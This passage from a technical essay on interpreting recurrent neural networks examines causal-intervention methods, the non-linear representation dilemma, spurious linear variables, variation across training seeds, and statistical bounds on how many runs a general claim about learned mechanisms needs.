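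The second is an incomplete swap. If the learned directions capture 95 per cent of the count, the new value is 0.95 times the source's count plus 0.05 times the target's. With a source count of 15 and a target count of 3, the new value is 14.4, which the network would treat as 14. The error is 5 per cent of the difference between the counts, so swaps fail only when the counts differ by more than ten. The alignment map would produce this pattern even if the network's own counts were perfectly separate.

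The scores with different maps suggest that the second mechanism matters. In the Multi-Object GRUs, replacing the rotation with a linear map cut failures from 5.4 to 0.9 per cent, although the linear map is more flexible and could also have hidden a fault in the network. Large counts were also rarer in the data, because every input with many items passes through the small counts first. This imbalance affected both the networks' training and the fitting of the maps.

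The smooth fall is therefore evidence against describing the count as interchangeable symbols that a researcher can swap freely. It is weaker evidence about whether the network has discrete states. State equivalence depends on the outputs that follow each history, and these networks gave nearly perfect outputs on ordinary inputs of up to 20 items. A network can have 20 separate regions for its counts and still respond unevenly to hidden states that a researcher has combined from two runs.

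When Grant and colleagues plotted the count direction in the 20-neuron LSTM, the value moved in steps close to whole numbers. But it took an extra step at the go signal, as though another item had arrived, and jumped back by two at the first response, neither of which happens in the program. The swaps involved only items and responses, so they did not test the go signal, where the network visibly departed from the program.

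### Codes that rotations miss

The low score of the Same-Object GRUs could mean that they have no count, or that they store it in a form a rotation cannot isolate. One of these networks seems to use an unusual method that neither program describes, judging by the two directions along which its hidden state varied most. While the network read items, its hidden state moved along a line. At the go signal, it jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved along that one in the same direction, at a speed that depended on the number of items.

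A linear map nevertheless controlled the count in the Same-Object GRUs 99 per cent of the time. Grant and colleagues conclude only that a linear map can recover separate count and phase variables from the hidden state and use them to steer the network. They do not conclude that the Same-Object GRUs have these variables, as the Multi-Object networks do.

Csordás and colleagues found that their smallest GRUs store each symbol in a sequence at a different scale, and even a linear map cannot isolate single symbols in this code. It works roughly like a decimal number. The digits 4, 7 and 2 can be stored as 0.472, where each place is worth a tenth of the one before. Changing the second digit to 3 means subtracting 0.04, but no direction holds that digit alone because all three lie along the same line. To read the digits in order, a machine outputs the one with the largest scale, 4, then subtracts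 0.4 and continues with 0.072.

After failing to find a separate subspace for each position in the smaller networks, the researchers looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighbouring symbols. Swapping these worked 97 per cent of the time in networks with 256 neurons and 54 per cent with 128, but only 1 per cent with 48 or 64. When they inspected the smallest networks, they saw that every gate closed gradually over the sequence, so each symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before.

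To replace a symbol at position j, they added a scaled difference to the hidden state:

h(new) = h + s(j) × (vector for the new symbol − vector for the old symbol)

The scale s(j) depends on the position, mainly through an exponential term. Replacements using this scale worked more than 80 per cent of the time in the smallest networks. In a control test, accuracy was only 21 per cent when the terms that made the scale depend on position were fixed instead of learned.

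DAS worked on networks of the same size that did not receive their own previous output as input, so the method itself did not cause the failure in the small networks. The networks without this input could not subtract each symbol after producing it, and had learned linear codes instead. The scaled intervention also worked about 95 per cent of the time in the largest networks, which had a separate subspace for each position. An intervention can therefore succeed even when the network's code has a simpler description than the intervention assumes.

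The obvious response to a failed linear test is to allow more flexible maps, but they create a different problem.

### Any program in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any program and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
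- Every layer gives different inputs different hidden states.
- In every layer, some hidden state produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the program.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because every input has its own hidden state, an unrestricted map can treat each one separately, like an entry in a lookup table. It can assign each hidden state the value that the program's variable would have for that input. After a swap, it can select a hidden state from which the network produces the output that the program predicts. The map then carries out the program's computation, and the network only converts the selected hidden state into an output.

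The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that did not solve the task. In one task, language models had to complete a sentence about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed program had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the researchers reached an IIA of 100 per cent on untrained language models with random weights. They also fitted the program to small trained models that had failed to learn the task.

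In another experiment, the network had only three layers of 16 neurons, while the most flexible map had ten layers. The network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or differed in both. Even before the network was trained, the IIA for a program that solves this task was over 80 per cent.

This kind of false result is harder to produce with a recurrent network if the test covers enough later steps. The theorem's third condition requires a hidden state that gives one correct output, but in a counting or parity task, the hidden state created by the swap must lead to correct outputs for every later symbol. The map has no further influence after the swap. An untrained network probably has no hidden state from which it would track parity correctly for the next 50 symbols. A test that scores only the next output lacks this protection.

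### Replies to the theorem

Sutter and colleagues themselves reply that the proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training would find one that works on new inputs. They call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the map that had worked perfectly before had a low IIA. But the maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, even on untrained models, so an ordinary held-out set would not have revealed the problem.

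Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but argue that it is less damaging than it seems. On their account, a network implements a program only relative to a chosen class of maps. If any map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every program that fits in it. They accept this consequence because even a contrived map would give a researcher real control over the network.

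Philosophers met the same difficulty long before neural networks were common. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to machine states is allowed, almost any object carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between the system's parts. The theorem implies that this requirement is still too weak if the parts can be arbitrary functions of the whole system.

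Geiger and colleagues reject the step from implementation to explanation. In their view, a good explanation helps predict what the system will do in cases nobody has examined. If a child compares two pairs of pictures by judging each pair as "same" or "different" and then comparing the judgements, the child should also be able to do a new version with arrows instead of faces. A lookup table fitted to the old pictures makes no prediction about arrows. They cite research in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether language models would succeed on changed versions of a task.

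This reply saves the method but weakens the internal claim. "This network contains the rule's states" is now incomplete unless the researcher specifies which maps were allowed. The reply also makes prediction on new cases part of the evidence, so the internal claim depends more on the kind of long-input test that premise 3 requires.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss networks that follow a program almost perfectly. Strictly speaking, such a network implements a slightly different program, one that includes its errors. They suggest that the simpler program may still explain more, for example if it predicts behaviour better. That would favour calling the drifting cell a counter on short inputs, where the simpler description is accurate, but not on long ones, where it makes false predictions.

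### False variables from linear maps

Limiting the maps to linear ones does not entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. The value along the first direction then sets how far the map moves the hidden state along the second. In the two-neuron counter, the idle number r corresponds to the first direction and c to the second.

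They tested this with a rule that no competent language model should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. A rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could make the model obey the rule after swaps. It was enough that the model stored the subject's gender and could produce plural verbs. They proved that such a linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

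In a less artificial case, the proposed variable was the carry from the ones column to the tens column when a language model with 8 billion parameters added two-digit numbers. Rotations could not find it, but the slightly more flexible map could. Removing the two directions it found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1. Intervening on the directions could change the answer, but the model hardly needed them to add. Sutter and colleagues note that other parts of the model might have made up for the loss, so the result is strong evidence but not proof.

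They also plotted the model's output at every point in the plane of the two directions. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular inputs lay in the region where the model produced singular verbs, and plural inputs lay in the region where it produced plural ones. For the false variables, both groups of inputs lay in the same output region, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

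Both checks would work on a recurrent network. In the two-neuron counter, fixing r at zero would leave every answer correct. This would show that the Up-Up program's high IIA depended on a number the network did not use.

### Hidden states that never occur

A swap can also mislead by creating a hidden state that the network would never reach on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the hidden states for one class fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of the point (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same happens with almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also examined three common kinds of intervention on real models, and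 all three produced hidden states that differed measurably from natural ones.

Some of these differences are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others are not. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand, adding the average difference between class A and class B to a class B input changed the answer to A, as intended. For one of the two inputs, however, the change came entirely from a neuron that stays at zero for every natural input of either class. The experiment would have seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network does not use on natural inputs.

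After the swap, a researcher can follow the recurrent network's hidden state. If it soon returns to values that occur naturally for the new count or state, most of the later outputs come from the network's usual behaviour. If it does not, the correct outputs may depend on unusual pathways.

### Choosing controls

The class of maps can change which program seems to fit the network best. Grant and colleagues wrote a third counting program to match the parallel lines they had seen in the Same-Object GRU. It moves along an interval of fixed length, with a step size that depends on the number of items. Its IIA was 58 per cent with a rotation, higher than the average for either of the other programs, but 89 per cent with a linear map, lower than both. The third program's figures come from a single seed, so the comparison is rough, but a researcher who had tried only one class of maps would have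 seen only one of these rankings. Reporting results for single neurons, rotations and linear maps together shows how much the conclusion depends on which is used.

Testing rival programs is useful only if they make different predictions after a swap. The third program also served as a check that linear maps do not fit everything, because it reached only 72 per cent on a Multi-Object GRU. However, this check does not help to decide between two programs that both score above 95 per cent.

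Untrained networks provide a baseline for the map. In the Multi-Object GRUs, the IIA of rotations started near zero and rose at about the same time as task accuracy. This is the hoped-for result, but an untrained network that cannot produce a correct sequence of responses would score badly with most maps anyway. Sutter and colleagues found a similar pattern for linear maps in a language model with 410 million parameters, where IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, while an eight-layer map fitted the program almost perfectly throughout training. The simplest map that works is therefore more informative than the highest IIA any map can reach.

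Testing on held-out values is stricter than testing on new samples of familiar values, as the failure on unfamiliar names showed. Grant and colleagues fitted maps on some classes of an artificial task and tested them on other classes that used the same underlying variables. Maps that created more unnatural hidden states during training generally did worse on the new classes. Adding a penalty that kept the swapped states close to natural ones improved the results.

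For the counting networks, an equivalent test would fit the map on swaps with counts from 1 to 10 and measure IIA on counts from 11 to 20. If the network stores the count along one direction in equal steps, a map that finds this direction should still work on the larger counts. A map that learned a separate response for each count from 1 to 10 would have no response for 11.

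## What variation between training runs shows

Probes, extracted automata and interventions all examine one trained network at a time. Premise 5 is that other training runs give the same result, and it can fail in ways that do not matter equally. Suppose a researcher trains ten parity networks that differ only in their seeds. The ten networks could differ in

- which neurons carry the parity state
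- the geometry of the hidden states, meaning the distances and angles between them
- the mechanism that holds the state and updates it
- the answers on inputs unlike those in training.

### Renumbering the neurons

A neuron's position in the hidden state is arbitrary. Suppose an Elman network has two neurons with these recurrent weights:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 2 | 0 |
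| To neuron 2 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 1 feeds back into itself, like the quotation neuron, and neuron 2 only receives neuron 1's previous value. Swapping the numbers of the two neurons gives a different table:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 1 | 0 | 1 |
| To neuron 2 | 0 | 2 |

*Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that renumbering a recurrent network's neurons must reorder the rows and columns of the recurrent weights in the same way. If the input weights, output weights and biases move with their neurons, the automaton and the network's output on every string stay the same. But a researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would find the stored variable in one network and miss it in the other.

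*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2024) describes a second symmetry, in which neurons change sign. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh neuron, along with its bias, reverses the sign of the neuron's value but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Together, the two symmetries give a network with n tanh neurons n! × 2ⁿ versions that compute the same function, which is 48 versions for three neurons and about 10²⁵⁴ for 128.

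Training usually starts from weights drawn in the same way for every neuron, so a parity neuron is equally likely to form at any position. If each 128-neuron network has a single parity neuron, it will be in the same position in about one of every 128 pairs of runs. A parity neuron that always appeared in position 12 would suggest that the runs shared their starting weights.

Training runs can differ in more than the order of their neurons. One run may store the state in a single neuron and another may spread it over ten, as the two messy memory cells did on a smaller scale. Reordering the neurons can't turn one of these networks into the other, but both can have the same automaton. If the update is linear and its matrix is unrestricted, any invertible mixture of the neurons gives another network with the same outputs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports something similar in transformers,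 where models trained from two seeds learned the same features up to a rotation.

### Geometry and mechanism across 2,880 networks

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used 30 random seeds for each combination of four architectures (including Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs), two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty.

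The task closest to a finite automaton had three input channels, each usually 0 but occasionally 1 or −1. The network had to keep reporting the last non-zero input on each channel. This amounts to three copies of the quotation task, so the automaton has 2³ = 8 states once every channel has received a non-zero input.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the geometry of pairs of networks by measuring how well a linear transformation could align their hidden states on the same inputs. Networks with the same design or activation function tended to have similar geometry, and the geometry differed systematically between designs.

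To compare mechanisms, the researchers looked for fixed points, hidden states that the update leaves unchanged when no new input arrives. The quotation neuron has stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96. The networks typically had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of remembered values, with unstable ones between them. The researchers started each network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded where the hidden state went. The resulting diagrams were very similar across designs, even where the geometry differed.

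This is good evidence that many runs share a mechanism, with two limits. The diagrams show where the hidden state goes without input, so they are not the automaton's transition table. The method also required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded those with an unusual number. These were less than 10 per cent of the networks, but they were the most likely to work differently.

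The geometry results also show that a high similarity score may reflect the networks' design rather than anything they learned. On another task, which required adding up one of two noisy signals, a trained and an untrained network could score as more alike than two trained networks with different activation functions.

### Runs that agree only in training

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety. Their simplest network had two neurons and had to move from the point (1, 0) to (0, 1) by time 10. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random starts. Some settled near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and others passed through it once and then decayed to zero. All three kinds were in the right place at time 10, but a test at time 20 would have distinguished them.

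Turner and colleagues trained 400 simple recurrent networks, each with 20 to 50 neurons, on a harder task. The network received two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and had to produce a third after the same delay. The networks' outputs were nearly the same on intervals from the training range but differed markedly on other intervals. One network followed the same path through its hidden-state space during both delays. When the second pulse was late, this network reached the end of the path and responded before the pulse arrived.

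The researchers then reduced each network to a diagram, grouping hidden states that had the same output and the same past and future under the possible inputs. Four diagrams covered 93 per cent of the 400 networks, so a few mechanisms produced most of the varied behaviour. The two most common types worked the same way on the training intervals and differed only in what happened after the response. The most common type among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 simple networks, so a general claim about the mechanism would have to be limited to a particular network design.

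Turner and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because their tasks differ. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used tasks that require an informative output at every step, while Turner and colleagues used tasks that require one only at the end of a trial. When Turner and colleagues tried the earlier study's noisy-signal task, they too found only differences of degree. If they are right, parity networks that must report the current state after every symbol should vary less than networks trained only on the final answer.

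Language-like tasks can show the same gap between training and new inputs. *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018) compared 50 seeds of a network that turns one sequence into another. All 50 scored above 99 per cent on the standard test, but their scores had a standard deviation of 20.6 percentage points on unusually long inputs and 13.4 on inputs with repeated symbols. Seeds that did well on one of these two tests tended to do badly on the other (correlation −0.71).

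### What makes runs more alike

Several features of the task, the network and the training affect how much runs differ. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks, with 50 seeds for each setting. The networks learned to perform the flip-flop memory task described above, produce sine waves, compare two pulses separated by a delay, and track a position from speed and direction. The researchers trained every network until it reached a fixed low error, then measured variation at three levels.

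Variation in behaviour was measured as the standard deviation of the networks' errors when the trial or delay was doubled in length. For dynamics, a linear rule was fitted to how each network's hidden state moved over time, and the rules were compared after the rotation or reflection that best aligned them. For weights, the neurons of each pair of networks were renumbered to make the recurrent weights as similar as possible, and the remaining distance was measured.

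| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Stronger feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
| Larger network | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

The harder tasks usually had more independent channels, such as more bits to remember. Fewer ways of moving the hidden state can meet these stricter demands, which would explain why the dynamics become more similar across training runs. Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on its random initial ones. The result for larger networks holds when feature learning is held fixed. Widening an ordinary network tends to weaken feature learning, which can make the dynamics more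 varied instead.

Feature learning matters most for premise 5. As feature learning increased, the networks' dynamics became more alike, but their errors on longer trials became larger and more varied. Similar plots from several seeds therefore can't replace testing each seed on long inputs.

The weight results are harder to interpret. The distance allows for renumbering but not for sign changes, so two tanh networks that compute the same thing can count as different. All three measures also show only which settings bring runs closer together, not whether any two runs have the same states.

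### Agreement that comes from training

Even if every seed finds the same mechanism, the task may not require it. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on the three-channel memory task. They trained networks the ordinary way, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights, and found that one network's hidden states could be used to predict another's almost perfectly. They then trained a new network with a penalty for hidden states that could be used to predict those of an earlier one.

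The new network had no stable fixed points at the eight remembered combinations. Although its hidden state kept oscillating, it performed the task with slight but noticeable imperfections in its output. Ordinary training therefore tends to find stable fixed points, but the task can be done without them, at least approximately. This is consistent with Casey's theorem, which requires a separate region for each state but not a fixed point inside it.

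*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) also found very different dynamics on the same task, but by moving trained networks through the space of weights that solve it. Undirected walks produced differences about as large as those between separately trained networks, and steered walks produced larger ones. Training more seeds might not have found these networks, because it samples only the solutions that the training procedure tends to produce.

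The general claim concerns networks trained in a particular way, so agreement between such networks is the right evidence for it, even if the training causes the agreement. The evidence does not extend to networks trained differently, or to brains. Even networks trained the same way may differ in features that the task leaves open. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks that had to produce rhythms in several frequency bands were consistent in one band but varied in the relations between the others, probably because the wider bands allowed more solutions.

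### Which conclusions the differences weaken

Two networks that produce the same output for every string have the same minimal automaton, even if their neurons, geometry or mechanisms differ, because state equivalence depends only on outputs. If their outputs differ for any string, at least one of the networks has not learned the rule.

| Difference between runs | Could every run still have the rule's states? | General claim it weakens |
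|---|---|---|
| Which neurons carry the state | Yes | A claim about a numbered neuron |
| Geometry | Yes | A claim about a shape, such as tight clusters |
| Mechanism | Yes, if all the answers agree | A claim about that mechanism |
| Answers on new inputs | No | The claim that these networks learn the rule |

None of these differences directly weakens a behavioural or internal claim about one network, since neither claim needs premise 5. But failures on other seeds are a reason to test that network harder, because they show that the training data did not guarantee the right answers. For example, if the other runs fail at 200 symbols, testing this network only up to 150 is not enough.

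Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, likewise distinguishes describing one model from generalising to a population of models. Trott examined transformer components that attend to the preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. These components emerged at about the same point in training, but their position in the network was less consistent. A claim can therefore generalise in one respect and not in another. *Position* (2026) points out that researchers who find a mechanism in a language model typically do not know whether a model trained from another seed has it.

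### How many seeds a general claim needs

If a fraction p of all possible runs show some structure, n independent runs will all show it with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the fraction:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all showing the structure | Lower bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |
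| 59 | 95% |

If five out of five training runs have the structure, the 95 per cent lower bound on the share of all runs that have it is only 55 per cent, because at that rate five successes in a row would still happen one time in 20. With four out of five, the bound falls to 34 per cent. Lakretz and colleagues found that 19 of 20 Italian language models held the subject's number in the same way, which gives a bound of 78 per cent.

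All ten LSTMs that El-Naggar and colleagues tested on strings of 1,000 brackets got every string wrong. By the same calculation, and at the same confidence level, at least 74 per cent of LSTMs trained that way should also get every string wrong.

The bound assumes that the runs are independent and that the researcher decided in advance what would count as showing the structure. It also applies only to one training set-up. Van Rossem and Saxe could have run any number of seeds with small starting weights without seeing the memorised trees that larger starting weights can leave.

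### Averages that match no run

An average accuracy of 75 per cent on parity could come from ten runs that each score about 75 per cent, or from five perfect runs and five that score at chance, about 50 per cent. In the second case, half the networks may have learned the rule, and no network scores near the average. A standard deviation helps, but it does not show whether the scores form two groups or spread out evenly. A plot of every score does show this, and it is practical with ten or even 50 runs.

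*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) recommends separating how often runs succeed from how well the successful ones perform. In its experiments, the average score rose smoothly with model size, while the most common score jumped. The chance of success rose gradually, and the jump came when successful runs became more common than failed ones.

A small number of seeds can miss one of the groups. If one run in five fails, five seeds will show no failures about 33 per cent of the time.

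### Separating seeds from test items

Scores can differ between seeds because the networks differ or because the test is imprecise. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured both sources of variation in LSTMs that had to find a red ball in a small grid world while seeing only part of it. The networks chose their moves partly at random, so the same network could succeed on a map once and fail the next time.

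Across 30 seeds, the average success rate on 64 test maps was 84 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Reveron-Fonseca ran each trained network three more times on the same maps and treated each result as a sum:

result = average + seed + map + seed-and-map combination + noise

The map term covers maps that are hard for every network, and the combination term covers maps that suit some networks better than others. Noise accounted for only 16 per cent of the variance between the seeds' scores. Repeating the test on one network typically changed its score by about 3.5 points, much less than the difference between networks.

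A yes-or-no verdict on the same networks was far less reliable. A network was judged to have learned the task if its success rate was at least 75 per cent at two checks in a row during training, and 26 of the 30 LSTMs passed. But noise accounted for 76 per cent of the variance in the verdict, and repeating the checks on the same saved networks changed the verdict for eight of the 30. A score close to a threshold can fall on either side by chance. This also affects the lower bounds above, which are calculated as if every verdict were correct.

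How to reduce the noise depends on where it comes from. Reveron-Fonseca estimated that detecting a 10-point advantage over a network without memory would take 11 seeds using final success rates. Testing each network three times would reduce this only to nine, because most of the variation was between networks. Using the yes-or-no verdict instead would take 93 seeds, or 46 with three tests per network. For claims about new maps, adding test maps mattered more than adding seeds.

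An ordinary recurrent network that classifies strings gives the same result each time it is tested on the same strings, but the choice of strings can still favour some seeds. One check is to split the test strings in half and see whether the seeds that do best on one half also do best on the other. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) made this comparison for image classifiers with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. Some seeds scored above 95 per cent, but the paper concludes that these networks would be no more accurate than the others on unseen images.

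Close agreement between seeds can also make results look more precise than they are. When *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with human brain scans, scores for one brain region hardly differed between seeds. The uncertainty from the choice of test images was much larger and left the comparison between training methods unresolved.

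Repeating a result across more seeds makes it less likely to be a fluke of one run, but does not show which variable the network stores. Reveron-Fonseca's LSTMs beat a small memoryless network on 29 of 30 seeds and tied on the other, with an average lead of 25 points. This looked like strong evidence that the LSTMs remembered what they had seen. But most of their advantage came from keeping time: in a second experiment with 20 new seeds, a memoryless network the size of the LSTM came within 3.3 points of it when given the number of steps elapsed.

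### Leaving out failed runs

Reporting only the best run can make a rare structure look typical. If one run in five has a clean parity neuron, a researcher who trains five networks has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one to report. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports accuracies from 89.0 to 90.8 per cent for an image classifier trained with 10,000 seeds. Most were between 89.5 and 90.5, so the best and worst runs were unrepresentative.

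Reporting the best seed is legitimate when the claim is only that something can happen. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports its best seeds because its proofs show how to construct a solution. It also reports the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds.

A study can also leave out runs that failed the task if its claim covers only networks that learned it. For example, if 20 parity networks are trained alike and only the eight that learn the task contain the two states, the other 12 are not evidence against the claim that networks that learn parity contain those states.

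| Claim | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that learn the task contain the states | 8 of 8 | 69% |
| Networks trained this way contain the states | 8 of 20 | 22% |

Both rows are correct, but the eight successes alone cannot support the second claim, so a researcher should also report how many runs failed. Huang and colleagues' rule of comparing only networks that reached a fixed training error is sound for their conclusions, which concern networks that solved the task.

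Researchers should exclude runs based on task performance, not on the structure under study. Maheswaranathan and colleagues selected partly on the result itself when they discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points. Accuracy on very long strings is a borderline criterion, because a network that stays correct on them almost has to keep the rule's states apart. Finding those states in every network that passed is therefore less surprising than it seems. Selecting on training accuracy makes the claim easier to disprove.

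The researcher should also set the threshold for a successful run in advance. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) reports accuracies of 31.5, 48.7, 62.2, 81.1 and 82.0 per cent for five seeds of one training method for small language models. It counts runs below 55 per cent as collapsed, which leaves three successes with an average of 75 per cent. A threshold of 65 per cent would leave two, with an average of 82 per cent.

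### When only the analysis varies

Two analyses of the same network can disagree. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied methods that search a transformer for a circuit, the small set of connections responsible for some behaviour. They kept the model fixed and repeated the search on 100 resampled versions of the data. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, which is about 72 shared connections if each circuit has 100. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to below 10 per cent.

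This instability can be avoided. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image networks whose results overlapped by 97 per cent on average when it was repeated with 40 random seeds for the analysis. But a method that gives consistent results may still disagree with another method. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

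Automaton extraction has the same weakness, since the success rate Wang and colleagues reported depended heavily on the number of clusters. A researcher who finds different automata in two parity networks should first repeat the extraction on one of them, with new sample strings and new starting points for the clusters. If repeating the extraction changes the automaton as much as switching networks did, the comparison is no evidence that training caused the difference.
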